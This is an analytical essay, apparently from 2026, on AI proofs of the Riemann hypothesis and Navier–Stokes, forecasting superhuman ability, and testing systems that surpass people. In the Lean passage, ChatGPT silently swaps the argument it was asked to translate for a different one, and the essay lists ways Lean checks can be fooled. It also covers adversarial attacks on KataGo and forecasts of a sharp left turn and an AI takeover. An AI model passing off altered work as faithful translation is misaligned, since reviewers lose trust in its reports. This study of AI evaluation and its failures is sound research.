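Brian Conrey, an expert on the zeta function, told AFP that he didn't think any human had been close to finding the Riemann proof, but that there would be simpler ways to do it, according to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026). Alpöge also expects other mathematicians to simplify it massively. If they are right, the proof was beyond human mathematicians when it appeared but will not stay that way.

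Tao's essay explains how this could happen. He divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and canonicalization. In canonicalization, the result becomes part of the standard theory and is "given its right proof rather than its first proof", one that uses the natural level of generality and makes the connections to neighbouring results clear. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable, and the one that AI tools are least able to speed up.

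First proofs by people are often clumsy too. Louis de Branges's proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, a problem about functions of complex numbers, came at the end of a 385-page manuscript in 1984. Other mathematicians studied it, and the version he published the next year was 16 pages long. A hard-to-read first proof is therefore weak evidence that its central idea is beyond human understanding.

Tao says that machine-written proofs often dwell on trivial points and rush through or even obscure the new ones. They can also be too smooth. When a person writes up a proof, readers can see where the difficulty lay from an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. Tao learned a lot from struggling with the papers of the analyst Jean Bourgain. If a system presents every step as equally easy, readers may finish the paper without knowing which step mattered. Better writing could correct these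 faults without changing the mathematics.

The volume of results is a more lasting obstacle. Tao expects proofs to go from scarce to abundant, with far more correct ones than experts have time to absorb. Many of the October papers run to over 100 pages. If a specialist needed a month to understand one, all 722 would take about 60 years of one person's work. Thousands of mathematicians could easily do that much work once, but not every few weeks. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that 28 Fields medallists had already warned, in an open letter after the Navier–Stokes result, that AI companies risked closing lines of research without producing new understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians signed the letter.

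The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more hopeful about the ideas themselves. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 cases, they could use them to do many new things. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, and says the alternative is to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. The work on the Riemann proof in November fell between these two options. People decided what to shorten and explain, and AI systems did much of the rewriting.

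None of the proofs has yet been found to contain an idea that people can't grasp. Such an idea would resemble the longest chess endgames, in that even after years of simplification, mathematicians could check a step by computer but could explain it only by listing thousands of cases. The Riemann proof is the most likely to contain one, because people have had the least time to study it and because Claude supplied parts that its human author did not understand. People have shortened the proof quickly, which is evidence against this, but a proof can become shorter without becoming clearer, and the latest of these explanations came only ten days after Alpöge's announcement.

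## Can superhuman abilities be predicted from human ones?

A weak chess player facing a master can predict that the master will win, but not which moves the master will make. Yudkowsky calls this combination Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, an editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

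Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* argues that anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's chess moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict all its moves. They could still predict the result, because they knew that it chose its moves to win.

Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each turn, an observer estimates how likely Deep Blue is to choose each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the forecast of the result is very different. A surprising move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue plays it, the move suggests that the program found something the observer missed.

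Predicting results in this way requires knowing a system's goal and having evidence that the system is good at achieving it. The task must also have room for improvement, which noughts and crosses lacks.

### What an Elo rating predicts

The Elo system turns this confidence about results into a number. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

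expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The Elo formula predicts a chess player's average score per game from the rating gap, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.91. For a gap of 800 points, it is 1 ÷ 1.01, or 0.99. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so the formula can also predict results between players who have never met. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 above C, A should score 0.99 against C. Testers can therefore rate chess programs against one another even when no person can compete with them.

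The formula leaves a lot unpredicted. An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. It is the same for a player rated 1200 against a beginner rated 800 as for a program rated 3500 against one rated 3100. It doesn't show whether the stronger player uses the same ideas more accurately or has ideas the weaker one could never follow. The formula also treats strength as a single scale, so it can't predict the result when an opponent who loses to everyone else has found one program's weakness. Ratings also come from past games, so they don't show how strong next year's program will be.

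### How long AI took to cross the human range

The research group AI Impacts estimated how long programs took to get from beginner level to better than the best people. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a period of about 49 years. The period starts in 1957, with a program rated about 800, and ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and passed the highest human rating of the time, Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov nine years earlier, but winning one match does not establish a higher rating.

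*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) give similar periods for two other board games. The exception is image recognition, covered in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020).

| Task | Beginner level | Better than the best people | Years between |
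|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Between about 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The standards for image classification were much lower than those for the games, and nobody devotes a career to classifying images as some people do to chess. The beginner level came from five people who tried the task, and the top level from one person who had practised on a few hundred pictures.

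Chess programs improved at about the same rate before and after they reached human champion level. They gained about 43 rating points a year on the way from beginner to champion and about 47 a year over the next 14 years, by the end of which the best program had reached 3558. The early ratings are rough, and ratings among programs are not strictly comparable with ratings among people, but there is no sign that progress paused or sped up at the human level. In draughts, programs took another 13 years after passing the best human player to reach perfect play, the limit set by the rules of the game.

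These long crossings count against Yudkowsky's argument that human abilities occupy a narrow band on the scale of possible minds, with the "village idiot" close to Einstein. He reasons that all human brains have nearly the same design, so AI might cross the band almost at once. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* replies that breaking one part can make a machine much worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a part would improve it. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people's abilities could vary widely even if the best human brains were very hard to match.

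AI improved much faster in mathematics than in the board games. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reports that Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2024. They needed several days of computing, and people had to translate the problems for them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 28 months later. Those 28 months cover only the upper part of the human range, but chess programs took about forty years to get from a rating of 1300, below the average player's, to 2800. AI Impacts had warned that the time AI took to cross the human range in the past would be a poor guide if AI began to improve in a substantially different way.

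### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures progress in human working time. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to complete tasks at which the model has a 50 per cent success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

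METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with a task's length in place of an opponent's rating:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

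Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work alone, and it depends heavily on the type of task. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

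The measure is least reliable for the most capable models. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and it now has too few that these models fail. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

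Data on human performance are also worst for long tasks. METR estimates how long most of these tasks take people because it lacks measured times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

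If no person can do a task, t has no value. Setting t to infinity doesn't help, because the formula then gives a zero chance of success for any finite horizon, and a single success would make the horizon infinite. The Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved in 167 years, has no sensible finite value of t either.

Another way to define a model's time horizon is the task length at which it starts to do worse than people, who also succeed less often as tasks get longer. This definition fails even sooner, because once the model's success rate falls no faster than people's, that length can become absurdly large or cease to exist. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses this problem. The time a task takes people is a useful unit for abilities that differ from theirs in degree, but it can't measure abilities that people lack.

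### What mathematicians expected

Several mathematicians publicly predicted what AI would do, and their predictions can now be compared with the results of 2026. The earliest was Gowers, who asked in a 2000 essay whether mathematics would exist in 2099. He expected computers to become helpful assistants and then to overtake people at proving theorems during the century. He was right about the direction, and only a quarter of the way through the century, AI produced the first proofs of famous theorems that no person had managed to prove.

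In December 2025, Tao told Live Science that "in the next few years" AI would attempt thousands of conjectures and solve many of them, including a few high-profile ones. Ten months later, OpenAI released hundreds of solutions. Tao correctly predicted the form of this progress, which came early in the period he gave.

In January 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said the models of the time were at "about the level of a contest problem". He allowed that people might get more out of them with some work, but not that much more. Alberto points out that the contest-problem comparison was obsolete by May, when OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

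In an exchange reported in February, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer told a worried student that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" (The Indian Express, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026). He had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. Hairer and his colleagues were then starting First Proof, the trial with unpublished research problems, and the best public systems struggled with many of the questions in their preliminary tests. Within a week of the challenge, AI systems had solved more than half of the problems, though some had human help (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). The second round in June gave Hairer's view some support. The best model scored 6 out of 10, and *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the systems still fell short of top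 mathematicians.

By August, James Maynard of Oxford saw the kind of contribution that Hairer had found missing. Claude had just raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on Riemann's line, and Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. He also said that there was "no pathway for any of these approaches" to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude proved it with a different approach, based on Stepanov's method. Maynard may well have been right about the August approaches, but their limits didn't show that a proof was far off, because an AI system can look for other methods.

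People remember remarks like these because of what happened next, so the remarks aren't a fair sample of expert opinion. They also give limited support to the idea that forecasters went wrong by assuming human-like limits, because Litt and Hairer were describing what models had done so far, and the models then improved. That assumption more likely lies behind the belief that the problems people find hardest must be the last ones AI solves. The Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample to that belief, since OpenAI's model failed at more than 90% of the problems it tried in October, most of them less famous.

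Forecasters who ignored human difficulty and extrapolated from AI's own record were also too cautious. One group of researchers measured time horizons for models that answer without writing a chain of thought. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put that model's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes in September. Alberto was enthusiastic about AI mathematics in August, but still imagined the Riemann hypothesis being resolved "next year". The simplest explanation is that they all underestimated the pace of improvement.

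Forecasters expected too little of AI in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but too much in everyday research, where tasks depend on context and success is harder to define. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with records of real work at AI companies. At OpenAI, agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. At Google, the tasks were about 9 minutes long. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

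### Would a change come abruptly?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares used "sharp left turn" to mean a point when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but the training that kept it well behaved does not. People who expect such a turn often cite human history. Human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without outside help. Language models have improved because developers supplied more data, larger networks and better training. A system that could produce ideas, discard the bad ones and keep building on the rest would not need that help, so the record of earlier models might be a poor guide to what it could do.

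Critics reply that performance improves slowly as computing power increases. By one estimate, the computing needed for initial training grows as the 20th power of the accuracy required. Raising accuracy by ten per cent would take nearly seven times as much computing, and doubling it would take about a million times as much. Developers would have time to learn from each generation of models before the next. Defenders answer that this limits gains from computing, whereas people made their gains by accumulating knowledge, without any change in their brains. Some defenders accept that the change could take a couple of years.

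Smooth progress so far can't settle this dispute, because those who predict a sharp turn say it hasn't begun. The crossing times can't settle it either, because they measure how fast researchers improved their programs, and a single program can improve much faster. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman Go in three days.

More direct evidence comes from METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. METR's team had not expected so large an effect. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and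 other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Doubling the rate of progress also would not produce a sudden jump unless faster research kept increasing the rate further.

Many people revised their forecasts after METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that explosive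 improvement would take AI past every human expert before 2029, and his median date for AI automating all work was 2040.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question whether AI's success in mathematics is a good guide to its performance in other fields. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but think AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt.

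METR's latest tests found gaps in what models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time horizons with longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

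Checkability doesn't explain every difference, though. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents working alone succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Programs can test much of that code, so the low figure probably has other causes, such as the need to know a large existing system.

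Mathematics also requires judgement. Lean can confirm a finished proof, but it can't identify which of a hundred approaches is worth a day's work, and Claude made choices of that sort in the Riemann proof. Patel's inference is reasonable if the judgement models acquire from checkable problems carries over to choosing research directions. If it doesn't, models could go on proving famous theorems for years and still produce test designs that METR's staff find useless.

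## How can a system be tested when no person performs better?

Many tests of AI compare a system's answers with ones that experts supplied. The experts' mistakes hardly matter while the system is much worse than they are, but they matter a great deal once it is better. Suppose the answer key to a yes-or-no test is right 95 per cent of the time. A system that is also right 95 per cent of the time, but makes its own unrelated mistakes, will agree with the key on 90.5 per cent of the questions. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time will score 94.1, and a perfect one will score 95. Only a system that repeats every mistake in the key can score 100. The test therefore barely separates an excellent system from a perfect one, and it ranks an exact imitator of the experts above both.

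Some tasks need no answer key. The rules of chess decide who won, and anyone can check a number's factors by multiplying them. Testing is harder when nobody can check an answer independently, or can do so only too late. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives several examples. Chess results show which program is stronger, but not which moves were mistakes. Nobody can check a forecast about 2035 until then. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody will find out whether the suspect would have committed a crime on bail.

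Testers can also compare an AI's finished work with a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

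The index is still informative because even the best of these models falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects. It also relies on people to judge the work, which they can keep doing after systems outperform them, because many clients can judge a design or an animation that they could not have made. But the index cannot distinguish a system that is always slightly better than the professional from one that is always far better, since both would score 100 per cent. The present score also does not show how many of the successful projects were only as good as the professional's.

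### Looking for contradictions

Fluri and colleagues propose asking a system several related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. If a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. A model that gives a lower figure has made at least one bad forecast, even if nobody can tell which. In general, a tester needs to know how the questions are related and how the right answers must therefore be related. Both relations have to be simple enough for a person to verify.

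Chess has many such relations. Playing the only legal move should not change the evaluation of a position. Neither should rotating the board by 90 degrees when there is no castling and there are no pawns, which move in only one direction. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that evaluates positions on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns, then rotated and reflected them. The program's evaluations of the original and transformed positions differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent, or about 180 positions.

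Those positions were artificial, and a program could play well for years without encountering one. The researchers also took 400,000 positions from a database of games and checked whether Leela's evaluation changed after its own recommended move. It changed by more than 0.5 in 0.03 per cent of cases, or about 120. In one, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put the chance at zero, because White could force checkmate. Even a beginner who didn't know the best move could see that the two evaluations conflict.

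More search made the program more consistent, but less than proportionally. When it examined eight times as many positions, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. An algorithm that searched for bad cases, by altering positions and keeping those that produced the largest contradictions, found up to nine times as many serious contradictions as random sampling did.

Fluri and colleagues found far more contradictions when they applied the same method to language models' forecasts. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 questions and counted a contradiction as strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

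| What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong contradictions | GPT-4, strong contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Forecasts for two events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The high figures for Bayes' rule, in the last row, partly reflect the scoring. The rule requires the chance of A given B, multiplied by the chance of B, to equal the chance of B given A, multiplied by the chance of A. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between these two products, so a difference of only 0.04 counted as a strong contradiction. In the first row, the sum of the two chances had to differ from 1 by more than 0.2 to count as one.

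In a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. The researchers then made each suspect's record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases, or 5 per cent, the model refused a suspect bail but granted it when the record was made worse. These models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because the rules of probability apply however capable a forecaster becomes.

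A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but a system can pass consistency tests without being accurate. A forecaster that answered 50 per cent to every question would pass the tests of negation, rewording and Bayes' rule. Developers can also remove one type of contradiction without improving anything else. A chess program that averaged its evaluations over all eight orientations of the board would give the same evaluation for each, but that evaluation could still be wrong. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions on the negation test fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but those on the rewording test rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

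Consistency would be a more useful test if more consistent systems also tended to be more accurate. In 2024, Paleka, Tramèr and other researchers measured contradictions in forecasts by how much money a trader could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60 per cent chance of winning. A trader could sell it a 60-cent ticket on each candidate that pays a dollar if that candidate wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most a dollar. The researchers found that language models whose forecasts allowed less of this profit also tended to be more accurate. That supports using consistency to compare forecasters before the results are known. But the models they compared were within the human range, and the link might not hold for a system trained to be consistent.

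### Training an opponent to find the weakness

A tester who can't name the best move in a position can still check whether a program loses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that researchers have used to grade professionals' moves. The attacking program learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers.

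The first attacker used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training, and won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. This looks like a technicality, although KataGo had trained under those rules. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, the attacker lost all of the next thousand games.

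A second attacker, trained against this repaired version, gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. The attacker won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. Even with ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour, an unrepaired version lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

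The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. On the Elo scale, though, a 97 per cent win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, which would put the attacker far above every human player.

People could learn the trick too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since used the trick against several other leading programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had found this weakness.

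KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that arise during the attack. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They put one program through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program, which then learned to beat that attacker. They also built a program of top human strength around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was causing the weakness.

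| Defended program | Simulations per move | Games won by a new ring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against attackers trained specifically to beat them, and new attacks often needed only a fraction of the computing that had gone into the defended program. One attacker also learned an entirely different trick, which makes KataGo repeatedly give away two stones for no reason. The defences still helped, because attacks required more computing and most worked less often when the defended program searched more. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, so defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually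 produce a program that nobody could exploit, though nobody had managed this by mid-2024.

These results show that high average strength is little evidence of how a program performs in the worst case. An average weights each position by how often it arises, but an opponent can choose which positions arise. A program that misjudges one position in a million will almost never lose because of it in ordinary play, but it may lose every game to someone who knows how to reach that position. This problem occurred in Go even though it should have been easy to avoid there, since each program trains against an opponent that is trying to beat it. In self-play, that opponent is a copy with the same blind spots. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause, because changing the network's design did not remove the weakness.

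A successful attack, like a contradiction, proves that the system has a fault, but an attack can fail even when faults exist. Attacks also need a clear definition of failure, which the final score provides in Go. If an AI system recommended an economic policy that no expert could assess, an attacker might search for situations in which it recommended something absurd, but would miss subtle and costly mistakes.

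### What a Lean certificate guarantees

Formal checking is the only one of these methods that can show an answer is right. The language Lean has a kernel, a small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones and from the basic axioms of mathematics. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows from those axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. The same check therefore works for a system that is far better than any mathematician.

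The guarantee covers only the exact statement in the code. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists ways people can fool themselves or others. A user can add a false axiom, or use the command "sorry" to skip part of a proof. It is also easy to name a complicated statement "TheRiemannHypothesis" when it means something else, or to redefine the whole numbers so that a trivial claim looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. People can also change a statement's meaning by mistake. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and an ordinary formula copied without allowing for this may become a different claim.

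Mathematicians therefore had several things to check after Levent Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The most important was the formal statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described such a statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts had reviewed that statement before there was any proof it could be made to fit.

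The Lean and Mathlib communities described the other checks in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the exported proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the export was inert, so any malicious instructions in the original files could not affect these checks.

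Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a public log of the checks by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. The log records that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled, that the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a rebuild on a computer without a network connection matched all of the exported proof's more than 61.5 billion bytes.

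Even when a computer has checked a theorem, people may still need to ask whether the written proof they read is correct. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced both a written proof and a computer-checked version in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they do not match. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not judge the written proof. They argue that the code doesn't confirm the written proof, because in places it proves different intermediate results by different arguments.

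Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a false argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. ChatGPT instead wrote a valid proof using the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. When an AI system's only target is code that Lean accepts, it can succeed by repairing or replacing the argument it was supposed to translate.

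In one mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof, the written version needs information about four extra derivatives (rates of change) to bound the size of a certain function, while the Lean version needs five. Both add up an infinite series whose terms shrink as a power of the distance from the origin in a plane, using the third power in the written version and the fourth in the Lean version. Any power above the second gives a finite total, so this difference looks harmless. In another mismatch, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a substantially different method.

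The theorem stands despite these differences, because Lean accepted the whole chain of results that leads to it. But the differences matter to people who want to learn from the proof. A mathematician who borrows a lemma from the written version can't rely on the certificate, because Lean may never have checked that lemma. Bastounis and colleagues want written proofs to go through ordinary peer review, even when Lean has confirmed the theorem. Explanations of the Riemann proof need the same care. That proof began as code, so its certificate is secure, but an explanation an AI system wrote afterwards could describe an argument that isn't in the code.

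Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, translating mathematical text faithfully is harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result concerns the worst case and doesn't prevent people from comparing one paper with one piece of code. The researchers made such comparisons themselves with help from ChatGPT, which took about three minutes to find each of the two mismatches described here. Confirming the mismatches by hand was slow and delicate.

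Formal checking works best where people can state exactly what they want. It can show that a theorem is true, but "a fair settlement" or "a good research plan" has no agreed formal definition. In such fields, testers have to look for contradictions in the system's answers, try to make it fail, and have people judge the results.

### Uneven abilities

Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe AI as "strange intelligence" and expect it to combine superhuman insight with surprising errors, even within a single field. KataGo fits this description closely. It would score far above any person on a test that samples typical Go positions, but could score below an amateur on one built around rings of stones.

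In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly made the broader objection that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns. An overall score does depend on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose a system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in planning, and a person scores 60 in both. With equal weights, the system is ahead by 65 to 60. If planning counts double, the person is ahead by 60 to about 57.

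Kelly's argument doesn't set a limit on what AI can do. A system that scored 90 in mathematics and 70 in planning would be ahead of the person however the two scores were weighted, and a system could beat people on every ability that is measured. Testers should report a separate score for each ability instead of one overall number, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in an AI system. A person who can prove a hard theorem can almost certainly follow a simple instruction, but an AI system that can prove the theorem may not be able to.

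In her 2019 book on AI, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that her student Will Landecker trained to tell whether a photograph contained an animal. It did well partly by relying on blurred backgrounds, which are common in animal photographs because photographers focus on the animal. In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues tested AI models on puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that changes one grid of coloured squares into another. They asked for the rule as well as the answer. Some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial features of the grids more often than people's did. Marking only the answers would not have revealed this difference.

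### Do odd errors show a different kind of process?

Mistakes can reveal more about a process than successes do. Two students who both get a sum right may have used any correct method, but if both get the same strange wrong answer, they probably made the same slip. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues applied this idea to image recognition. They measured whether two observers tend to be wrong about the same pictures:

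error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right about 90 per cent of the pictures and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A value of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they make all their errors on the same pictures.

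Geirhos and colleagues found that the networks' errors overlapped strongly with one another's, but overlapped with people's errors hardly more than chance would predict. They concluded that people and networks probably used very different strategies. A year later, they reported that networks trained on far more pictures often made errors more like people's, although a clear gap remained. Some of the original difference therefore came from the amount of training data, which is a difference of degree.

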